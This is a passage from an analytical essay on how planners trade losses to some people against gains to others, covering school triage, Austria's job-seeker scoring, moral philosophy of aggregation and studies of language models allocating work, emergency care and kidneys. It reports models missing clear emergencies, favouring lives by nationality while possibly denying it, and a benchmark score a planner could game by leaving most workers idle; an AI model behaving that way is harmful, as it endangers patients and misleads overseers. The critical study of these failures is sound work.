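One school can't show how common this was. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's public schools after two reforms, a district programme in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect there in 2002. After each reform, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the least advantaged, which is the pattern triage would produce.

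But Education Next's *Accountability Incentives*, by the education researcher Matthew Springer, found no such pattern among 300,000 pupils in a western state. Schools there tested each child in autumn and spring, so he could compare progress within a single year. In schools that had missed their federal target, the pupils furthest below the standard in maths gained about 0.20 standard deviations more than expected, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. This was roughly twice the gain of pupils just below the standard. Pupils already above the standard didn't lose ground in these schools.

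Both findings may be right. The western state was rural and mostly white, with small schools, and between 53% and 90% of its pupils met the maths standard, depending on the grade and year. Where most pupils pass, even a weak pupil may be close to the pass mark, and helping her raises the school's score. In a district where many pupils are far below the mark, a school would help many others before her. If so, how much triage a target causes depends on where somebody sets the pass mark. Springer warned that his result didn't disprove documented cases in particular schools.

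The long-term evidence from Texas is also mixed. Education Next (2022) reports lasting gains for pupils at schools that risked falling below a minimum standard. But pressure to reach a higher rating brought no benefit and may have led schools to adopt strategies that did lasting harm.

Lawmakers chose to reward the number of passes, and teachers sorted the pupils. Parents would have found the sorting hard to detect, because a child who got no help and failed looked like a child who couldn't pass. Pass rates hid it too, but it shows up when you compare the progress of pupils who started at different levels, as Springer did.

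### Job seekers in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a computer model to sort people in a similar way. It estimated each job seeker's chances of finding work and placed her in one of three groups. The high group had at least a 66% chance of three months' regular employment within the next seven months. The low group had less than a 25% chance of six months' employment within two years. Everyone else was in the middle group. The AMS planned to concentrate expensive measures, such as training courses, on the middle group, because the high group would probably find jobs anyway and the low group probably wouldn't even with training.

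The model's inputs included age, education, health, citizenship and work history. In a version of the formula published in 2018, being a woman lowered the score (the logarithm of the odds) by 0.14, and having someone to care for lowered it by another 0.15, but only for women. A man with a chance of exactly 66% would be in the high group, while a woman with care duties and an otherwise identical record would have a chance of about 59% and be in the middle group.

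The AMS defended the deductions as an accurate description of a labour market that treats women worse. The woman in this example benefits, because the middle group has better access to training. But the same deduction could cause a woman near the lower threshold to lose that access. The agency also argued that money for training is limited, that the low group would get other support better suited to it, and that a counsellor would always make the final decision.

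Most of these points are reasonable, and an agency that can't train everybody has to choose somehow. But the model predicted who would find work, not who would benefit from training. Suppose a course raises one person's chance of a job from 20% to 40% and another's from 50% to 55%. The first person gains four times as much, but the model would tend to place her in the low group. This treats a low chance of a job as a proxy for a low benefit from training, and nobody can check the proxy if the low group never gets trained. The agency could have tested it by offering courses to a random sample of that group.

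For the same reason, neither a job seeker nor her counsellor would know whether a course would have worked for her, even if the counsellor told her which group she was in and why.

The legal dispute was about data protection. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, when the AMS had planned to introduce it nationally. A federal court lifted the ban that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling in December 2023 and sent the case back. It accepted that the AMS had a legal basis for processing the data, but wanted to know how far counsellors, the agency's main safeguard, relied on the score in practice. If the score largely determined their decisions, the system could count as automated decision-making, which European law restricts.

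### Would people do better?

Supporters of such systems can reply that human discretion writes people off too, and the evidence here supports them. The Texas teachers did so without a model, and Dutch officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents on suspicion alone. An Austrian counsellor without a score would still have to guess who was worth a training course, and might rely on the same facts about age and motherhood without recording them. By contrast, anyone who obtains the AMS formula can see how much it deducts for being a woman.

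A formula makes the same mistake everywhere. If one counsellor underestimates older women, an older woman looking for work may get a fairer assessment from another, but a national model will underestimate her in every office in the country. People who work alongside a model don't necessarily correct its mistakes. Officials in the Dutch system reviewed the flagged applications by hand, without knowing why the model had given them a high score. Knowing only that a parent's application scored high doesn't help a reviewer much in deciding whether the model is wrong.

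Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an account of it in 2025. The city left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, but an early version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reduced the difference by adjusting the training data. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, so the city abandoned it.

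One pilot in one city doesn't prove that a fair model is impossible. To its credit, Amsterdam looked for wrong flags group by group and stopped when it found them, which the Dutch tax authority hadn't done. A test on past data would not have been enough, because the adjusted model had looked acceptable on that data.

Checks like this one need a model to examine and an office that can switch it off. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines harms that emerge when many AI agents interact and that nobody could deduce from any single agent. One of its scenarios, a thought experiment set in social welfare, is about "implicit social scoring". If this happened, a claimant might be turned away because of a score that no official had introduced, and there would be no threshold to lower.

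## Whether losses to some can be justified by gains to others

A planner could count everyone, measure their welfare perfectly and still sacrifice some of them. Suppose the town's council really wants the largest total, and the planner can again move a carer, so that the resident at 1 loses her only point and the residents at 3 and 5 gain one each. The total rises from 60 to 61. A better measure wouldn't change the planner's choice, so the dispute is about whether the largest total is the right goal.

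The case for moving the carer goes like this:

1. The town's welfare is the sum of its residents' welfare.
2. An outcome with a larger sum is better.
3. A planner should bring about the best outcome it can.
4. Moving the carer gives the largest sum.
5. So the planner should move the carer.

The example guarantees premise 4, but philosophers have disputed all the others.

### Do losses to different people add up?

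Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, doubted that losses to different people add up in any way that matters. He argued, for example, that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. He also imagined having a drug that could save either five people, who each need a fifth of it, or David, who needs all of it. Most people would save the five, because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek would toss a coin, even with fifty people on the other side. If someone told David that the five deaths would be worse, he could ask, "Worse for whom?", since none of the five would lose more than he would.

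Taurek also argued that David could keep the drug if he owned it, and that anyone else who owned it could make the same choice on his behalf. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David's permission covers only saving *himself*. Most people think you may save your own arm rather than a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that you may save one stranger's arm rather than another's life when you would lose nothing by saving either.

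Parfit saw nothing mysterious about adding up the suffering of different people. Someone who has fifty headaches suffers more than someone who has one, and might prefer a single migraine to all fifty. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering, although no one person feels all of it. But someone who has fifty headaches one after another never feels all of that suffering at once, and people have no trouble adding it up.

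He accepted that there is some reason to give David an equal chance, but thought the five lives outweighed it. Saving more people doesn't treat David as worth less than the others: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a position in between, on which a coin toss may be right if the groups are nearly equal, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001.

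Parfit seems right that it makes sense to add up different people's losses. But David could agree that five deaths are a greater total loss than one and still want to know why he should be the one to die.

### The separateness of persons

Many people would accept a painful operation this year to be healthy for the next ten. The same person gets the pain and the health, so the health can make up for the pain. When the planner moves the carer, the resident at 1 bears the loss and two other people get the gain. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism treats a whole society as if it were one person, and so ignores the *separateness of persons*. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society is only individual people, not a being that can give something up for its own later good. On his view, whoever sacrifices one person for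 the rest is using that person.

A utilitarian can answer that she thinks a point of welfare matters equally whoever gets it, which doesn't require mistaking society for a person. The objection also applies to more than utilitarianism. If the town taxes the resident at 9 to pay for a second carer, nothing makes up for that resident's loss. Nozick accepted this and opposed taxes that redistribute income. Rawls agreed that people are separate but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about taxation, because he wanted institutions to work to the advantage of the worst-off. The separateness of persons gives a planner reason to look for a justification that the loser herself could accept, but it doesn't establish what that justification would be.

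Giving priority to the worse-off makes it harder to justify moving the carer. On the square-root measure, the resident at 1 loses a full point, while her two neighbours together gain about half a point. Enough gains to others would still outweigh her loss. If all nine neighbours gained one point of welfare each, the sum of square roots would rise by about 0.7 after subtracting her loss.

### One complaint at a time

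Someone can believe that a larger sum is better and still deny that a planner should always bring it about. Parfit suggested that one could do this by saying that the most urgent claim doesn't always belong to the side where the outcome would be worse.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an example of such a claim in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and waiting won't make his injury worse. Suppose his hour of shocks is as bad as 100,000 viewers each missing fifteen minutes. If ten million people are watching, the total loss from interrupting the broadcast is a hundred times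 as large as the loss from leaving him there.

Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once. On his theory, *contractualism*, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people can object to a principle only on their own behalf. The viewers therefore can't pool their complaints, and no single viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's.

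Bertram doubted that most people would agree with Scanlon about the match. A reader of his post suggested that the example isn't really about numbers, because the viewers only miss a benefit while Jones suffers a harm. But if the interruption also gave every viewer a mild headache for a minute, most people would probably still rescue Jones, so the difference between harms and benefits doesn't seem to fully explain why.

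When the losses are equal, comparing complaints one at a time seems to lead back to Taurek's coin toss, because David and each of the five have the same complaint. Some contractualists reply that David's claim balances the claim of only one of the five, and that tossing a coin would ignore the other four. Critics object that a second person's claim tips the balance only if it is added to the first person's, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

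Another of Parfit's cases is harder to answer. Blue and a million other people will all die at 30 unless we help. We can let Blue live to 70, or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second option, while each of the others would lose only five under the first, so if we compare losses one person at a time, we should let Blue live to 70. Parfit thinks this is clearly wrong, and it's hard to disagree.

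Aggregation means adding up different people's gains and losses. Scanlon later said he had been "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation" (quoted in Zhang, 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*). *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried, 2015) concludes that many of the principles contractualists have proposed amount to aggregation under a different name.

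### Counting only serious claims

*Limited aggregation* lets claims add up only if they are serious enough compared with what is at stake for others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed a version of it to explain two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm.

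On his account, which Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* sets out step by step, a person's claim is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she is to begin with. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The planner then adds up the claims that count on each side and chooses the side with the larger total.

Suppose saving a life has a value of 100, saving a leg 20 and saving a finger 2, and a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it. Saving six legs then outweighs saving a life, by 120 to 100, but saving any number of fingers does not, because each finger falls below the threshold of 10.

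However, fingers can outweigh legs, and this creates a circle. Saving 150 fingers beats saving six legs, by 300 to 120. Saving six legs beats saving a life, and saving a life beats saving 150 fingers. Majority voting can produce the same kind of circle. The philosopher Alastair Norcross used a chain of this kind in 1997 to defend adding everything up. If enough slightly smaller harms can always outweigh a larger one, a long series of small steps leads from a death to a mild headache, and some number of headaches must be worse than a death. A supporter of limited aggregation has to say that the steps don't combine, because which claims count depends on what they are competing against.

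Combining two decisions can reverse the result of both, a related difficulty that Joe Horton raised and Hart describes in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Suppose a planner can help either the west or the east of a region.

| Decision | West | East | Planner helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emergency | 10 legs (200) | 150 fingers (300) | East |
| Second emergency | 1 life (100) | 6 legs (120) | East |
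| Both together | 1 life and 10 legs (300) | 6 legs (120); the fingers don't count | West |

The planner helps the east if it makes each decision separately. If it considers them together, the fingers at stake in the east no longer count because a life is at risk in the west, so it helps the west instead. An official who chose which emergencies to combine could therefore determine who got help.

Hart thinks limited aggregation can't avoid reversals like this but is still defensible. The combined decision in the table does look right, since the west stands to lose a life and more legs. But a planner that runs a whole region can't take all its decisions together, because somebody's life would then nearly always be at stake on each side, and smaller claims would almost never count. Tomlin argues that views of this kind break plausible rules of consistency, while Mann defends such views in *The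 relevance view*.

### Rescue, shared risk and known victims

A choice that saves five people but leaves one dead can involve quite different acts. In triage, a planner can't save everyone and must choose whom to treat. With a shared risk, such as a vaccine or a speed limit, almost everyone benefits, but a few people die, and nobody could have known beforehand who they would be. A planner can also harm a particular person to help others, for instance by withholding a drug from a patient to use his organs.

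The philosopher Frances Kamm compared two rules for ambulances. The first lets them speed to hospital if speeding saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. The second forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them if the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people accept the first rule but not the second, although under both rules one pedestrian dies for every five patients saved.

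Triage raises another problem when the same people always lose. Taurek imagined a Coast Guard captain whose ship is halfway between a large group at the north end of a volcanic island and a small group at the south end. Unlike the owner of the drug, the captain is using something in which all the islanders have an equal share. If no islander knows where she will be when the volcano erupts, a policy of going to the larger group gives each of them the best chance of rescue, and all could agree to it. But if a minority lives permanently in the south, the policy gives them less protection for the same contribution. Taurek thought they could fairly ask for lower payments or some other benefit in return. Parfit similarly suggested that if David gets no chance of rescue, the five should pay his share of the rescue service.

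The resident at 1 is in a similar position to the islanders in the south. If the council's rule is to send carers wherever they add the most points, it will pass her over every year, and she can see this before the council adopts the rule.

### Prospects or outcomes

Norcross also used speed limits to argue that people already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A lower limit would save some lives, yet few people think the government has to impose one. Contractualists have to explain how to justify the higher limit to the people who die.

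The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until one kills him in an accident that was nobody's fault. If we judge by *outcomes* (ex post), Bob's death is a far greater loss than anyone else's inconvenience, so he could reasonably reject a principle that allows driving. Nearly every useful but risky activity would then be wrong too. If we judge by *prospects* (ex ante), Bob had good reason to accept driving, because beforehand he had a tiny chance of dying and a near certainty of many benefits. Scanlon's 1998 book favoured outcomes, but he and most other contractualists now favour prospects or a mixture of the two.

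Judging by prospects can bring the total back in. If each of $N$ people is equally likely to end up in any of $N$ positions, with welfare levels $u_1, \dots, u_N$, then everyone's expected welfare is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} u_i$$

When everyone has the same prospects, each person's expected well-being equals the average. With a fixed population, the policy that gives everyone the best prospects is therefore the one with the largest total, so contractualists and utilitarians reach the same answer. They can disagree when people's prospects differ. The encyclopedia describes an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants none of the benefits of flying. Contractualists might tell him that he, too, benefits from a society where people can live as they choose, but this answer relies on a much broader principle than one about flying.

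Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging by prospects. In a case adapted from his, a virus threatens to kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. Another would keep 999 in every 1,000 perfectly healthy, but the virus would kill the rest. Suppose each child would be better off with a 0.1% risk of death than with the certainty of a limp.

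| What people know about the second vaccine | Expected deaths | Judged by prospects | Judged by outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell which children it will fail | 1,000 | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| A genetic test has identified those children | 1,000 | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

If we judge by prospects, running the test changes the answer even though it doesn't change how many children die. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that such views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who the victims are. These views could also give a planner a reason not to run the test, since under them the second vaccine is acceptable only while nobody knows whom it will kill. Rüger rejects Frick's argument for prioritizing identified lives over unidentified ones and recommends an amended version of judging by outcomes.

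In another example, by Sophia Reibetanz, the two methods lead to opposite conclusions. A hundred people are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Only one other person, Z, can disarm it, and he will certainly catch pneumonia if he does. If he doesn't, one of the workers will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each worker has a 1% chance of that injury, so her expected loss is a tenth of Z's. Z can therefore refuse if we compare prospects, but he should disarm the mine if we compare outcomes, because the injured worker's complaint is ten times as strong as his.

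Public health officials face a less dramatic version of this choice. Treating 100 people who each have a 10% risk of death might prevent 10 deaths, while treating 10,000 people who each have a 1% risk might prevent 100. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that judging by people's prospects fits our intuitions in many, but perhaps not all, cases where saving the most people conflicts with saving those most at risk. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they lived under. This would give weight to both the injured worker and everyone who shared her risk, but it leaves open how to balance harm against risk.

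### When a loss is acceptable

Most of these theories agree that an ambulance service with one crew and two simultaneous calls may send the crew to the house where it can save five people, even though someone in the other house will die. Three facts about this case matter. Every option leaves someone with a loss just as serious, and this choice leaves fewer people with that loss. Before the calls came in, the policy of saving more people also gave every resident the best chance of rescue, and nobody could tell who would lose by it.

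A utilitarian accepts the death because the total is larger. Someone who judges by prospects accepts it because the policy was best for each resident, and Taurek could accept it as a policy everyone had reason to agree to. Someone who believes in limited aggregation counts all six claims and sides with the five. Contractualists who judge by outcomes can accept it too, if they have a way to break ties between equal complaints.

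The agreement ends when one of these facts changes. If the loser suffers far more than anyone else would have, as Jones does, a utilitarian accepts the loss whenever enough people gain. Limited aggregation allows it only if the other people's claims are serious enough to count. If everyone could tell in advance who would lose, judging the policy by each person's prospects no longer supports it, but total welfare is unaffected. Compensation may help in some of these cases. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines when people can justify useful but risky activities to one another. A payment can't do much for someone who has died, though, and harming a particular person to benefit others remains the most disputed case. Nozick would forbid killing one patient to save five others with his organs, while a utilitarian would have to accept it if it produced the most total welfare.

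Whether to move the carer depends on the theory. Maximising the total favours moving her. Someone who compares complaints one at a time would probably leave her where she is, because the resident at 1 is the worst-off and would lose as much as either neighbour would gain. Judging by prospects also favours leaving her, since everyone knew who would lose. Limited aggregation could go either way. Each neighbour would gain a point, which is not trivial compared with the point the resident at 1 would lose, so both neighbours' claims may count, and together they might outweigh the resident's.

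## How language models divide resources and risks between people

A council can leave the decision about the carer to a language model without first choosing between these theories, but the model's answer will still favour somebody. Researchers have tested whom such answers favour by having models allocate work, kidneys and emergency care in invented cases.

A model may give a troubling answer because it has a stable preference that appears however the question is worded, because of the particular wording, or because it had no instructions about what mattered and fell back on a default. Removing a stable preference may take retraining, while a missing instruction may need only one more sentence in the prompt.

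### A mayor with twelve workers

Shi and colleagues' October 2025 benchmark covers 20 models released between March and September of that year. In each of 63 simulations, a model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns 50 tasks, mostly maths problems and factual questions, to twelve workers. Workers earn a commission for every assignment, even if their answer is wrong. If a worker fails a task, the mayor can give it to someone else.

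The score is the product of the return on investment (correct answers divided by computing cost) and one minus the Gini coefficient of the workers' task counts. Shi and colleagues also scored some simple rules that don't use a language model as the mayor.

| Who gets the next task | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.46 |
| One of the most productive workers | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.24 |
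| DeepSeek-V3-0324 decides (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.13 |
| A worker picked at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High decides (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 17.97 |
| One of the six most productive workers | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.01 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and giving the task to whoever had had the fewest beat all of them. (The bottom row is odd. Choosing among the six most productive workers should bring a much better return than choosing at random, and it hardly did.)

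All 20 models divided the work less equally than random choice did, but they gained rather little from the inequality. Their returns ranged from 35 to 69, far below the 122 that came from simply favouring the most productive workers. Since a utilitarian accepts inequality in exchange for a larger total, these results are weak support for Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation.

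Some of the inequality seems to have come from poor judgement. Each model began with a table of the workers' results on standard tests, and several kept relying on it after they had better information. With Grok 4 as mayor, the number of tasks a worker got correlated at 0.88 with the initial test results but only 0.26 with the worker's actual returns. With DeepSeek-V3-0324, the correlations were 0.56 with the test results and 0.76 with actual returns.

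The score is also a proxy. The rule that outscored every language model produced an equality of 0.25, which is what the town would have if three of the twelve workers shared all the tasks equally and the other nine got none. Shi and colleagues multiplied equality by return so that a planner couldn't score well by sacrificing one of them completely. But the return, unlike equality, isn't capped at 1, so a high enough return makes up for almost any inequality. If the return under this rule had been 17% higher with the same division of work, the rule would have come first. A council that trained a planner on this score could therefore get a record score from a plan that leaves nine workers idle.

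The workers were also smaller language models, not people. None of them had rent to pay or needed a task more than the others did, so the benchmark doesn't show how a model would treat someone like the resident at 1.

### More pressure, less room to think

The researchers prompted the models for an allocation that was both fair and efficient, but gave no weights and didn't mention that the score would multiply the two. A model near the bottom of the ranking may have weighted fairness and efficiency differently than the researchers intended.

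When Shi and colleagues limited the mayor's explanations to one sentence, eight of the nine models divided the work less equally. They take this to mean that models become more utilitarian when they think less. However, the return rose in only five of the nine. (This assumes that the columns in their detailed results, which seem to be mislabelled, show the Gini coefficient, the return and the output length.) Hunyuan-TurboS got worse in both respects, with its Gini coefficient rising from 0.55 to 0.74 and its return falling from 69 to 47, so the limit may simply have made some models worse at the job.

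The researchers also pressed ten models to be fairer. Promising a reward for equality or threatening a penalty for inequality raised the equality score by 0.08 on average. The promise lowered the return by about 7 points and the threat by about 6. Appeals to social norms, or to fairness as a value in itself, raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03. Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to abstract arguments. But a threat to punish inequality also makes clear to the model what the person in charge wants. Separating the two effects would require comparing the threat with a plain statement of how much equality should count.

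### The price of a missed emergency

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone does state the weights. They started from a finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues about ChatGPT Health, a consumer service released in early 2026. In written test cases, it had failed to send patients to hospital in more than half of the clear emergencies. It told some patients with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within a day or two.

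The system may not have recognised these emergencies, or it may have recognised them but required too much certainty before sending anyone to emergency care. To tell these explanations apart, Yamin and colleagues asked models how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, whether the patient should go.

Let $p$ be the probability that the patient needs emergency care, $m$ the cost of missing an emergency and $u$ the cost of an unnecessary visit. Staying at home has an expected cost of $pm$, and going has an expected cost of $(1-p)u$. Sending the patient is therefore better when

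$$p > \frac{u}{u+m}$$

| Cost of a missed emergency, in unnecessary visits | Send the patient if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |

Two systems can both estimate that a patient has a 30% chance of needing emergency care, but one may refer her to hospital while the other recommends staying at home.

The main comparison covered GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. All four ranked patients well. They would rate a random emergency as more likely to need urgent care than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. The decisions differed much more. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. When given no priorities, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent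 12% to 28% of the other patients unnecessarily.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, and unnecessary visits did not increase. Much of the danger therefore seems to have come from a missing instruction rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

A lower threshold can't be the whole explanation, because it would normally also send more healthy patients to hospital. Yamin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a single threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same rate of unnecessary visits. It may not have applied one threshold consistently. They couldn't check this on the service itself, because that version is no longer available and its maker hasn't disclosed the instructions it ran on.

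The evidence that the models rank patients well is also weaker than it appears. The main analysis used 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies. Each medical situation appeared in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 emergencies covered only four situations. In a larger set of 1,248 cases, which included cases doctors were unsure about and counted them as emergencies, the 95% to 99% fell to between 88% and 94%.

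GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs closely, even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the stated costs were extreme. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to them when they had little or no reasoning. The defaults also varied with the model and how much it reasoned, so a clinic that switched to a newer model could change how many emergencies it missed without anyone deciding to.

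No single cost ratio is correct, since a crowded hospital and an anxious parent may reasonably want different ones. But if nobody chooses a ratio, patients still bear the losses that result from the default, even though no one has judged those losses acceptable.

### Who gets the kidney

A stated cost does less to settle which of two patients should get a kidney, because people disagree about which facts should count at all. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from 2024 and early 2025 with people who had faced the same choices in earlier studies.

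When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with the human majority that the younger patient or the lighter drinker should get the kidney. They agreed less with the majority about dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more family members to support, but Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently favoured the one with fewer.

Larger differences appeared when the considerations conflicted. In one experiment, the patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, but they might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. In another set of contested cases, the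 models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to how long each patient had waited.

The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. In the first set of choices, 17% of the human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. A patient whom a model passed over would have little chance of a different decision elsewhere, as with Austria's national model for job seekers.

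Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin toss as a third option, much as Taurek would have done. People chose it fairly often, but the models hardly ever did. The researchers then offered other ways to avoid choosing a patient, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". Most models still picked a patient nearly every time, though the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

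The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. When a coin toss wasn't an option, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 54–58% to 69–77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%. When a coin toss was an option, the fine-tuned models began to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed.

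Of the results so far, these look the most like stable preferences, because a model gave nearly the same answer each time it was asked a question. But repeating a question doesn't test whether different wording would change the answer. Nobody had told the models or the human participants whether drinking should count against a patient, so the comparison between them is fair, but a hospital could tell its planner. The people in these studies also came mainly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations, and a model could agree with them and still be wrong.

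### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a much stronger claim about stable preferences. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved from a terminal illness. From thousands of such choices they estimated how much a model values each outcome, and then fitted a curve for each country $X$:

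$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the number of people saved, and $a_X$ and $b_X$ are constants. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves give equal value. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. The model might deny this preference if asked directly.

The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive to small changes. Suppose two countries have the same $a$. The exchange rate is then

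$$\frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{Japan}}} = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

With $a=1$ and a gap of 2.3 between the two values of $b$, the exchange rate is ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a different wording halves the gap, the rate falls to about three.

The wording was also ambiguous. The researchers asked models which state of the world they preferred, without stating that choosing one group meant letting the other die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the better news. A reader who reran the GPT-4o experiment with the published code got a rate of about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life with the original wording, and 1.7 when each option also stated who would die. One of the researchers replied that they had meant to compare states of the world, and that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

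Newer models still give consistent rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic method on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting. But a consistent ranking doesn't establish an exchange rate. Someone can reliably prefer tea to coffee without having a fixed number of coffees she would give up for a tea.

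Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that models' numerical judgements are inconsistent with one another. If a model estimates that a person would pay \$30 for one item and \$20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay \$10 to swap the second for the first. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers to such questions. They studied willingness to pay, not lives, so this is only indirect evidence about Mazeika and colleagues' rates. As *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes, Mazeika and colleagues treated leftover inconsistencies in the choices as random variation. That would be a mistake if the inconsistencies had a systematic cause, such as the wording.

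It's also uncertain how much these preferences affect what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer they were estimated to value most only a little over 60% of the time.

The results are much stronger evidence that the ranking is repeatable under a given wording than that the ten-to-one rate is accurate. But even a slight preference could do harm. If a planner always uses nationality to break ties between patients with equal claims, patients of the less-favored nationality lose every tie, whether the exchange rate is ten to one or 1.01 to one.

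### Several copies in discussion

A council might have several copies of a model discuss hard cases, hoping they would correct each other's mistakes. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of discussion with six models from late 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. Copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgement. They rated how acceptable it was to harm someone for the benefit of others, from 1 to 7.

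In dilemmas about harming a person directly, such as pushing one man to his death to save five people, the groups found the harm more acceptable than a single copy did. The odds of a higher acceptability rating rose by about 80%. All six models showed the shift, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. The discussion made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

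Human groups shift in the same direction, and one recent study traced this to greater attention to consequences. The shift in models is harder to explain. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so gave the best outcome. Groups of Llama 3.3 reportedly also became more favourable to some choices with the worst outcome, which no utilitarian would endorse. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. The paper reports that groups of models became more impartial overall, for example, but most of its estimates for individual models show them becoming less impartial.

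A model that changes its rating after talking to copies of itself doesn't have a fixed view about harming one person to save others. Keshmirian and colleagues told the groups of models to reach agreement, which may have contributed to the change. They compared the groups only with models working alone, so they can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of discussion.

A planner's work is closer to the impersonal cases, because moving a carer from one address to another harms someone the planner never meets. This is more like flipping the switch than pushing the man. If the result carries over from ratings to real allocations, having several copies discuss the move would make them neither more nor less willing to sacrifice the resident at 1.

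## Ways to keep a proxy from sacrificing people

If discussion between copies of a model won't protect the resident at 1, the council needs another way to protect her. It can make the planner pursue its proxy less aggressively, change the objective, or set up a way to find and correct mistakes after the planner starts work.

### Choosing at random from the good options

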